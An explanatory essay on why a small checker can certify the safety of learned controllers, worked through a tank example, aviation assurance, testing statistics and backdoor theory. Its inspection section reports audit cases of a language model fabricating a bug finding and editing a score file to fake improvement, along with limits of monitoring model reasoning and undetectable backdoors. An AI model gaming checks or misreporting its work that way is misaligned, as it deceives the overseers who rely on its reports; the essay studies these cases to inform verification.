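# Why a small checker's verdict can be trusted when the system producing the answer cannot be audited

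## A controller, its safety claim and the three ways to judge it

A controller, such as a thermostat or an aircraft's autopilot, is a program that reads the condition of a machine and chooses what the machine does next. Engineers have traditionally written controllers as formulas that other engineers could read and analyse. They now also train neural networks to do the job, or ask a language model to propose a controller, and nobody can follow in detail how such a system arrives at its answer. That makes it hard to judge a claim that the controlled machine is safe. One response, borrowed from computer science, is to ask for a *certificate* together with the controller. A certificate is data that a small separate program, the *checker*, can use to establish that the claim is true.

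Learned controllers already run industrial equipment. At an ENEOS Materials plant in Japan, operators of a distillation tower used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering waste heat, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the equipment maker Yokogawa. In 2022 a controller took over the valves. ENEOS and Yokogawa had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the controller after a field test of almost a year, and ENEOS now reports more than four years of routine operation.

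### A tank that must not overflow

A much simpler level-control problem is enough to define the terms. A tank 5 metres high has an inlet at the top and an outlet at the bottom. Once a minute, a controller sets the inlet for the next minute.

The *state* of a machine is the list of numbers that, together with future actions, determines how the machine will behave. For this tank, the state is a single number, the level h in metres. Other machines need more numbers, such as the two-tank system in *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025), where liquid runs from an upper tank into a lower one. Its state is the pair of levels, and the controller can change the lower level only through the upper tank's inlet.

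The state can differ from the reading on a gauge. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in England. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the causes, reports that the gauge display stuck at 3:05 the next morning while the level kept rising. The gauge's alarms did not sound because the reading never reached the levels that would trigger them. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that kept its lever in the working position. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded shortly after six.

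A *model* is the set of equations that engineers take to describe how the machine responds. Suppose that a tenth of the tank's contents drains away each minute and that the inlet adds q metres of level, where q can be anything from 0 to 1. The model is then

next level = 0.9h + q.

With the inlet fully open, a tank that starts at 3 metres overflows in the fourth minute. A controller is a rule π that turns the level into an inlet setting, q = π(h). Let the learned controller be about the smallest network possible, a single neuron with two trained numbers (its weight and its bias, both "weights" in loose usage):

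π(h) = max(0, 0.8 − 0.2h).

Putting the controller into the model gives the *closed loop*, in which the machine's state determines the action and the action determines the next state. Here, the next level is 0.9h + max(0, 0.8 − 0.2h). No choice of action remains, so the starting level determines every later level, to the extent that the model is right.

A *safety claim* also needs two sets of states. The *starting set* contains the states in which the machine may begin, here all levels from 0 to 3 metres. The *unsafe set* contains the states it must never enter, here levels of 5 metres and above. The claim is that the closed loop never enters the unsafe set if it starts anywhere in the starting set. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (2023) instead defines safety as the system remaining in a set of safe states for all future time. Both definitions rule out an overflow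 at any time, which is a much stronger requirement than safety over a fixed period.

The *specification* is the exact written form of the claim, including its sets, limits and assumptions. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a machine with two state variables. The starting set is a disc of radius 0.6 around the origin, the unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2), and each of the two control inputs must stay between −1 and 1. This specification does not depend on the method used to find the controller.

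### Certificates and checkers

Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, describe programs that return a certificate, or witness, with every answer. They write x for the input, y for the answer and w for the witness. The checker receives all three and tests a condition W(x, y, w). For the test to be worth anything, the following implication has to hold:

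φ(x) and W(x, y, w) together imply ψ(x, y).

Here φ is the condition that the input is legitimate, and ψ is the condition that the answer is correct. For the tank, x is the model with its starting and unsafe sets, y is the controller, and ψ is the safety claim.

The witness w for the tank can be a single number, 4. It marks a line at 4 metres that the level cannot cross (control engineers call a function that draws such a line a barrier certificate). The checker must confirm that every starting level is at or below 4, that every unsafe level is above 4, and that from any level between 0 and 4, the next level is again at most 4. The third condition holds because up to 4 metres the closed loop simplifies to 0.7h + 0.8, which is largest at h = 4, where it equals 3.6. The other two conditions also hold, so the checker accepts.

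A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim. A sound checker can still reject a true claim if the certificate is bad. For example, if somebody submits the number 2 instead of 4, the checker rejects it because the starting level can be as high as 3 metres, which is above the line. The tank is equally safe whichever number is submitted.

A checking method is *complete* if every true claim has some certificate that the checker would accept. Drawing one line across the tank is sound but not complete. A controller with abrupt jumps in its settings could skip a band of levels from which it would flood the tank. Its safety claim would be true, but no line would satisfy the third condition. Alkassar and colleagues do not prove completeness for their framework. Users lose no protection as a result, because the worst outcome is a correct answer without an acceptable witness.

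The *trusted base* consists of the parts that must work correctly for the verdict to hold. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for self-driving cars, defines it so that any part outside the base can fail without compromising safety. For the tank, the base includes the checker, the computer it runs on, the reasoning that leads from the three conditions to the claim, and whatever ensures that the plant uses the same two numbers that the checker read. It does not include the training run that produced the network. For the claim to hold for the real tank, the base must also include the tank model, the gauge and the inlet valve. A stuck gauge contributed to the overflow at Buncefield.

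### The producer, the controller and the claim

Much confusion about "trusting an AI controller" comes from treating the producer, the controller and the claim as one thing. The *producer* is whatever made the controller, the certificate or both. For the tank, it is a training run, including its data, reward and code, and the people who set it up. The controller is the resulting formula, with the numbers 0.8 and −0.2 in it. It is the same controller whether an honest engineer or a saboteur supplied those numbers.

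A controller can be easier or harder to understand than the system that produced it. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the procedure for training a network is simple enough for beginners to program as an exercise, but nobody can survey the trained network. The reverse is true in the two-variable example of Cao and colleagues. The producer is a language model whose inner workings nobody can follow, but the controller it proposes consists of two short fractions, −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and −x₂/(1 + x₂²), which a student could plot by hand.

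A safety claim can change from true to false while the controller stays the same. Under the tank's controller, the level settles at about 2.67 metres, so lowering the limit to 2.5 metres and allowing starting levels of up to 2 metres makes the claim false.

A claim about a controller also differs from a claim about the machine. Cao and colleagues verify a particular controller, and they contrast this with earlier research that verifies, for each state, that some admissible action would keep the machine safe. For the tank, a safe action always exists because somebody can shut the inlet, but this gives no assurance that the network will do so.

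### What the checker has to read

If the checking takes place before deployment, the checker needs the controller's formula or its weights. The third condition for the tank covers every level from 0 to 4 metres and includes π(h), so it can't be checked without the controller's two numbers. The checker only uses them in the calculation and doesn't need an explanation of why training produced −0.2.

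The same holds for networks with more than one neuron. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) works through a toy network with two inputs, two inner neurons and one output. The query is whether the output can lie between 4 and 5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Each neuron becomes a linear equation with the weights as coefficients, and each quantity gets a lower and an upper bound. A certificate that the answer is no consists of one multiplier per equation, chosen so that the weighted sum of the equations cannot equal zero within the bounds. Here the multipliers 0, 0 and 1 suffice. They leave only the last equation, in which the output equals twice the second neuron minus the first. The second neuron is at most 1 and the first is at least 0, so the output is at most 2 and cannot reach 4. A checker can confirm this by multiplication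 and addition, without any information about the network's purpose.

Checking can also take place at run time, once for every action. The controller is then the producer and must justify each action it proposes. In the design of Jackson and colleagues, the car's main controller submits a proposed action together with sensor data signed by the sensor units, so it can select readings but cannot forge them. A monitor checks this package and blocks or replaces the action if the evidence falls short. For the tank, the monitor checks only the level and the proposed action, without examining the controller's weights. Suppose the level is 3.8 metres and a controller of unknown construction requests 0.5 metres of inflow. The next level would be 3.42 + 0.5 = 3.92, which is below the line, so the monitor allows the action. A request for 0.7 would bring the level to 4.12, so the monitor would shut the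 inlet instead.

This difference matters because people call a system *opaque* either when they cannot understand it or when they have no access to it. *Data over dialogue* (2025) restates a well-known classification by Jenna Burrell that includes both senses. Developers may conceal a system's components on purpose, users may lack the training to read them, and the mathematics of a large network may not fit human ways of reasoning. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) calls the last kind "per se" opacity, which persists even for experts who can open every file. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) counts restricted access among the sources of opacity that are not inherent to the system.

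If a network's weights are available, the fact that nobody understands it does not in principle prevent either kind of checking. Checking is harder when the weights are hidden. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) reports a simulation in which the safety method could query a network for its outputs but had no formula for it. Nobody could then write down the closed loop, so the existing methods that the study used for comparison elsewhere could not be applied. Ordinary checking before deployment fails for the same reason. Run-time checking still works, because the network must output its action before the valve can move, and the checker can inspect that action.

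Cryptography provides an exception. A hospital may be unable to publish a network's weights because they could reveal patient data. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The owner first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without showing them, and then proves a property of that network. For networks of up to 2.9 million weights, producing the proof took 5 minutes and checking it took 10 seconds. The soundness of such a proof depends on a cheat having limited computing power. The proof also showed only that small changes to one given input do not change the network's classification of it, which is a narrower claim than the safety of a closed loop. The checker never saw the weights, but somebody with access to them had to produce the proof.

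### Three ways to judge the claim

Engineers who have to defend a safety claim often write a safety case, which Jackson and colleagues describe as a chain of many links. Some links concern the software, and others concern the physical surroundings or the people who operate the machine. Each link needs its own justification, and there are three broad ways to justify the one that concerns the controller.

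One way is to inspect the producer to see whether it can be relied on. This means examining what data and reward it was trained with, who wrote the code, how careful the developers were, and whether anything in the system's inner workings suggests a fault or a hidden aim. The engineers at ENEOS did some of this when they checked the controller's behaviour against their own knowledge of the process and trained it further if they found that behaviour hard to explain.

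Another way to judge the controller is to test it on samples and see whether it has worked so far. The samples may be simulated runs, selected states or days of real operation. The ENEOS controller ran the tower continuously for 840 hours from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and Control Global reports that no operator had to take over and no product missed its specification.

Another way is to check a certificate, which means asking whether a particular piece of evidence establishes a particular claim. For the tank, the evidence is the number 4, and the claim is that a level starting at or below 3 metres never reaches 5. One can answer the question by checking three inequalities.

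## Inspecting the system that produced the controller

Most people who rely on software have never read it. They assume that competent people wrote it and that other competent people reviewed it. For a learned controller, this becomes an argument with three premises:

1. People can read the producer.
2. What they read determines what the producer makes.
3. A producer without faults makes safe controllers.

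If all three hold, an inspector who finds no fault in the producer can accept the controller without examining it. For the tank, the inspector would read the training code, the reward and the data, then accept the numbers 0.8 and −0.2 without working out how they affect the level.

### How aviation inspects software

Aviation authorities rely on a careful version of this argument. Developers of airborne software follow the standard DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. The standard has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. The higher the level, the more evidence developers must give of how they planned, wrote, reviewed and tested the software.

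Much of this evidence consists of links from each requirement to its lines of code and its tests. Engineers write the requirements in words and break them down until a programmer can implement each one directly. Reviewers follow the links in both directions to find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised.

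These methods suit ordinary code because a reviewer can tell from each line what the computer will do. If the tank had a hand-written rule that closes the inlet when the water level rises above 4 metres, a reviewer could link that line to the requirement that the tank must not overflow.

Trained weights have no such links. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that there is no detailed design between the requirements and the weights, because training sets the weights. The tank's network is small enough for a reader to work out that the inlet closes at 4 metres, where 0.8 − 0.2h reaches zero, but in a network with thousands of weights, a reviewer cannot point to the ones that implement a given requirement.

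Test coverage also loses its meaning. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. Testing the tank's network at 2 metres uses both of its numbers and returns an inlet setting of 0.4, which covers the whole network without showing what happens at 3.8 metres.

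*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* adds that a trained system may answer the same input differently each time. This is true of language models that choose their words partly at random, but the tank's network always returns 0.4 at 2 metres. A controller of that kind still lacks a written reason for its response.

Regulators have responded by extending inspection to the training. In 2020, a project by the company Daedalean and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed a W-shaped development process. It adapts the usual development cycle to machine learning by adding steps for managing the data, training the network and verifying what it has learned. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, report that EASA will at first accept no machine learning in items at levels A or B. It will also accept only networks that learned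 from labelled examples before deployment. Its guidance does not yet fully cover reinforcement learning, which ENEOS and Yokogawa used to train their controller.

EASA also prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment (the producer), and it concentrates on examining the frozen network that will fly (the controller).

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, a case study of this process, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel trained a network to find airport signs in camera images. They treated the training images as part of the requirements and reviewed them as such. They conclude that such a network can meet the objectives for level D if it only reads signs aloud to a pilot. The same network would need level C if it could brake the aircraft, and level B or A if it guided an aircraft without a pilot. They found gaps in the available methods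 for those higher levels.

The network and its training are the same in all three uses, and only the consequences of a mistake differ. Level D evidence is enough for the first use because the pilot can still see the sign. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) puts the current limit at level C, for selected applications including reading runway signs.

### Whether people can read the producer

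In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no inspection tool can read every program and correctly report how it will behave. His theorem covers every property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends only on what a program computes and not on how it is written.

The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Suppose a tool could decide, for every program, whether it ever opens the tank's inlet. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P without access to the inlet and then opens the inlet. The new program opens the inlet exactly when P finishes, so the tool could also decide whether P finishes, which is impossible.

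Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer about every program, but people can still analyse particular programs, as with the three inequalities for the tank. The theorem also allows a tool that sometimes gives no answer, and therefore a sound checker that rejects some true claims.

The theorem does not apply to many networks, because their computations always finish. For a network built from neurons like the tank's, a procedure can always decide whether the output can exceed a limit when the inputs lie in a given range. However, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that such problems are NP-complete, which means that every known method can become impractically slow in the worst case as the network grows.

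The theorem applies more directly to producers. A training program, or a language model that can write and run code, may carry out almost any computation. No tool can determine for every such producer whether it will ever output an unsafe controller.

Access is a more ordinary problem. *Bounding the Black Box* observes that companies overwhelmingly deploy commercial models without revealing their weights. A customer who asks such a model to propose a controller therefore cannot inspect the model's weights.

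By 2026, developers could read part of what happens inside their own systems. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text through many layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated how a small change in those numbers affects the words the model will produce, then or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. The lens uses this average to turn the numbers at one point into a ranked list of words, which shows the concepts the model is ready to express, even if it never writes them.

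Several of their examples come from safety audits of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model had to find a bug in some code and failed, so it inserted one and claimed to have found it. The word "fake" appeared in the readout before the model's own text contained any word connected with deception. In another, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The readout contained "manipulation" while the model was writing the false values. An engineer who asks a language model for a controller would want to know about both kinds of behaviour.

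A readout that shows no sign of misconduct would be much weaker evidence. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all strategic reasoning passes through the part of the network that the lens can read, and they suggest that well-practised misconduct might bypass it. That part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the network's internal numbers beyond what a random comparison set explains. The lens can name only concepts that match a single entry in the system's vocabulary, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its readouts. The audit examples are individual cases, so they do not establish how often the method would miss a deception.

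Developers also have a simpler source of information. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second program can read it. But this became harder with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that developers need ways of auditing beyond reading it.

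OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company measured this under ordinary conditions. Astra performed tasks, and a second language model answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer. The second model saw only Astra's written reasoning, only its actions and final answers, or all of these.

When given only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence and was sometimes empty. When Astra wrote more, the gap largely closed in several test settings but remained in two. In one of those two, a patient's stated opinion had shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion.

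When given only the actions and answers, the second model did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI thinks part of that gain is an artefact of the tests. OpenAI also reports that Astra respects safety restrictions more reliably than its predecessor, so the decline is in how much outsiders can see and does not show that behaviour became worse. But if later generations decline in the same way, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that current monitoring would detect many kinds of misconduct.

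Design choices could reduce visibility further. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. They were less concerned about Astra itself than that other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read the reasoning steps. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain why Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning.

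### Whether the product matches what people read

Even if an inspector could read and understand every line of the training code, that might not be enough. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), using the example of a compiler, which translates the source code people read into the machine code a computer runs.

Thompson described a compiler with two hidden alterations. When it compiled the program that checks passwords at login, it added a secret password that always worked. When it compiled a new copy of the compiler, it added both alterations to the copy. Thompson could then remove the alterations from the source code. Anybody who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, but every compiler built with the altered one would still contain both alterations.

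The lecture shows that source code determines the product only if the tools that translate it are reliable, and that reading the source of those tools is not enough to establish that they are. The alteration can still be detected, because it remains in the machine code. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a test for it. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit.

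A learned controller's weights depend on the training software, its numerical libraries and the hardware, as well as on the files that an inspector reads. A checker's source code is far shorter, but it also has to be compiled.

Wheeler's test works because an engineer can compare two products exactly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a cryptography paper by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, shows that examining a trained network may not reveal a backdoor. A backdoor here is a hidden feature that lets somebody who knows a secret change the network's output by slightly changing its input.

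Goldwasser and her co-authors first consider an inspector who can only submit inputs and observe outputs. They prove that any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, can be given a backdoor that such an inspector cannot find. No efficient procedure will discover even one input on which the original and the backdoored version differ.

For certain simple types of network, an inspector who has the complete network and its training data still has no efficient way to determine whether it contains a backdoor. The saboteur follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and interferes only with the random numbers that the method uses, so the code and the data contain no fault for the inspector to find.

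Both proofs assume, as much of modern cryptography does, that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems. The proof about an inspector with full access covers only networks trained by particular methods. Neither proof is evidence that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a working controller.

The theorem also implies that no program can take clean networks of these types and efficiently produce sound certificates that they resist small changes to their inputs. Such a program could efficiently distinguish clean networks from those with backdoors, which the theorem rules out. Engineers can still choose a different type of network, or train a network and its certificate together.

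### Whether a good producer makes safe controllers

The remaining premise fails even when people can read the whole producer and it does exactly what they read. A lower overflow limit made the tank's safety claim false, although nobody had changed the controller or the code that trained it. The quality of the producer is therefore not enough to establish a claim that depends on something outside the producer.

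A system developed through a faultless process can also make errors that its requirements allow. In the study by Dmitriev and colleagues, the sign reader must achieve a precision of at least 95%, so up to one in 20 of the signs it reports may be wrong. A team could meet every objective for level D and still deliver a network that makes such errors. This error rate is acceptable when a pilot is looking at the same sign, but it would not support a claim that an aircraft without a pilot never enters a closed runway.

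Conversely, a training run with a serious bug might still arrive at 0.8 and −0.2. A good development record is a reason to expect fewer faults, and regulators are right to ask for one, but it is indirect evidence about the resulting controller.

### What inspection can find

An inspector can notice a problem that nobody thought to write a test or check for. Inspection therefore helps with validation ("did I build the right system?"), which *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, separates from verification ("did I build the system right?").

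Suppose the reward for the tank penalises only overflows. Someone reading it may realise that the controller could learn to switch the inlet valve between fully open and shut from one minute to the next, which would wear the valve out. The safety claim covers only the level, so a checker could accept this controller, and a tester who recorded only levels would pass it. Similarly, in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the language model raised the score as requested by editing the score file, and people had to look at how it had done this to see that the system was no better.

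Inspection can also explain a failure. A failed test identifies a state from which the tank overflows, and a rejected certificate may identify the inequality that does not hold, but neither explains why training produced those weights. The cause might be a badly chosen reward or too few training runs at high tank levels, and engineers need to know which before they retrain the controller. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects developers to document the whole path from the raw data to the final network, partly so that engineers can trace the causes of anomalies.

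Researchers can sometimes test an explanation of a network's behavior by changing the network's internals. Gurnee and colleagues trained the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when asked, then tested it without asking it to reflect. They gave it 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one, and asked for a progress report on each. On a scale from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the fabrication as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. When the researchers removed the internal directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The same removal had no effect on the model from before the training. The intervention therefore gave good evidence of how the training worked, whereas the drop in score alone would have shown only that it worked.

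## Testing the controller on sampled cases

A test runs the controller and records whether anything goes wrong. The tester doesn't need the training code, the weights or a theory of how the network works, so testing suits a system whose internals people cannot read or access. The rarer the failure a safety claim has to exclude, the less a given number of successful tests establishes.

### How many trials without failure a claim needs

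Suppose each trial of a controller fails with probability p, independently of the others. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester who wants to show that the failure rate is below p has to rule out luck. If the rate were p or higher, a record of n successes should have a probability of at most some small number α. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α and taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/α) / (−ln(1 − p)). For small p, −ln(1 − p) is almost exactly p, so the tester needs

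n ≈ ln(1/α) / p.

The confidence is then 1 − α. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so supporting a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 trials requires about 3,000 trials without failure. The 95% describes the test, meaning that a controller with a failure rate of p or more would pass at most one time in 20.

The formula also works with hours in place of trials. No operator had to take over during the 840 hours of the ENEOS field test. At 95% confidence, operators would have to take over less than once every 280 hours, or about 12 days.

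Safety requirements can be far stricter. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the figure most often quoted for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They point out that this is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Demonstrating it by testing would take about 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years.

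Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would shorten the wait for the first failure to 114 years, but they note that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

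Faster tests shorten the wait in proportion. The tank's controller acts 600 times in ten hours. If each action took a tenth of a second to test, the first failure would take about 1,900 years to appear under the same requirement. A computer that could simulate a minute of the tank's operation in a millionth of a second would need about a week. Butler and Finelli doubted that faster testing would help with flight control, where software handles ten or more inputs a second and usually takes up most of its computer's capacity. A simulation also tests the controller against equations for the tank, not the tank.

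Standards bodies know about this difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini quote earlier editions of the aviation standard DO-178C, which set no numerical targets for software errors because no available method could confirm them with enough confidence. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard notes how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way.

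### What a record without failures says about the future

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how long a machine that has not yet failed is likely to go on working. Suppose failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, and the tester starts with no opinion about λ. After t₀ hours without failure, the tester considers low rates more plausible than high ones and gives each rate the weight t₀e^(−λt₀). A machine with rate λ survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over all the rates gives

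probability of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so on this evidence alone the ENEOS controller had an even chance of running another 840 hours without an operator taking over. A tester who wanted to be 95% sure could predict this for only the next 44 hours.

The engineers at ENEOS also had evidence from comparing the controller's behaviour with their own knowledge of the process. The calculation can include such evidence in the tester's initial opinion about λ. But for very strict requirements, the conclusion depends almost entirely on that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the tester wants to show an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000. The tester can reach that conclusion only by more or less believing it before the test begins.

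Such a belief could come from the developer's track record. Suppose a training method has produced n controllers and all of them met the requirement. If the tester again starts with no opinion, the expected chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next controller still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. The calculation also assumes that the new controller resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

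### Repairing faults and voting

Developers normally repair a program when a test fails. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether the resulting improvement could count as evidence. One program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults before the program met the one-in-a-billion requirement, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

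Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, leaving only those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Another idea is to build several controllers and let them vote, but versions do not fail independently. If they did, and three versions each failed once in a million runs, two of them would fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

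Some inputs are hard for everybody, so a mistake by one version makes a mistake by another more likely. An engineer who trained three networks on the same data should expect the same problem, because all three would share any gaps in the data. Testing for a shared flaw takes as long as testing a single system. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a tester could run them for a century and probably not see it happen.

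### What driverless cars have shown by 2026

Driverless taxis have now driven far enough for a comparison based on real figures. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

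Real fleets will have some deaths, and the public may want to know whether they are safer than human drivers. The last column of the table gives the distance that a fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive for an 80% chance of showing that its rate is lower.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without the event to show a rate no higher | Miles to show that the rate is lower |
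|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas, according to the company's own data. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports an increase of 50 million miles since the previous report, which ran to March. At that rate, the fleet probably passed 275 million miles in July.

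Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved Waymo cars, none of which appears to have been Waymo's fault. Two of them, in San Francisco and Arizona, seem to fall within the 271.3 million miles. If both count as failures, the distance needed for the same claim rises from 275 million to about 580 million miles. If only deaths caused by the driverless car count, there may be no failures, but 1.09 is then the wrong comparison because it includes all road deaths, whoever caused them.

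The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, but doesn't list deaths separately. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, made its own comparison over roughly 50 million miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The institute's president still considers current data collection too poor for monitoring a large expansion, according to Infobae.

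Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo. In another case, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell onto the road below.

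Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers leave out untouched vehicles too. This is a reasonable way to keep the comparison fair, but it means the pickup truck's fall would not count against the car that had stopped in its way.

### A flaw that samples miss

Failures may also be concentrated in a small region of states. A drone's state might have six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. If its controller works everywhere except in one "cube" of states that covers a tenth of the range of each number, that cube fills 0.1⁶, or one millionth, of the space.

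If a tester picks 100,000 states at random, with every state equally likely, the chance that all of them miss the cube is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90%. The tester would need about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of hitting it. When the state is only one number, as for the tank, 100 samples would almost certainly reveal a fault covering a tenth of the range.

A region that fills a millionth of the space may still matter a lot, because a machine doesn't visit all its states equally often. The tank's level spends most of its time near 2.67 metres, where it settles. If the drone often hovers at a point inside the faulty cube, it may fail on its first flight even after passing 100,000 tests.

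A saboteur could make the region far smaller than this, as with the backdoors that Goldwasser and her co-authors constructed.

### When samples amount to a proof

Testing can still cover every state if the tester knows how quickly the result can change between states. Suppose a quantity f changes by at most L, called a Lipschitz constant, per unit of distance between two states. If every state lies within distance r of some tested state, f can be at most L × r higher at an untested state than at the nearest tested one.

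For the tank, the aim is to show that from any level between 0 and 4 metres, the next level is at most 4. Testing the levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives next levels of 0.8, 1.5, 2.2, 2.9 and 3.6. The next level changes by 0.7 metres for each metre of difference in the present level, and no level in the range is more than half a metre from a tested one. The next level can therefore never exceed 3.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 3.95 metres, which proves the claim for every level in the range, including those not tested.

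The proof depends on the figure 0.7, which came from the network's weights and the tank's equations and could not have come from any number of tests. Adding the sizes of the two slopes, 0.9 for the tank and 0.2 for the network, gives a rougher limit of 1.1. With that limit, five tests allow a next level of up to 4.15 metres, so the proof fails. Nine tests, half a metre apart, reduce that maximum to 3.875 metres, and the proof succeeds.

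The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With a spacing of one hundredth of the range, the tank needs about 100 tests, and the drone, whose state has six numbers, needs about 100⁶, or 10¹². At a million tests a second, the drone's tests would take about 12 days. A machine with 12 numbers in its state would need 10²⁴ tests, which would take more than 30 billion years.

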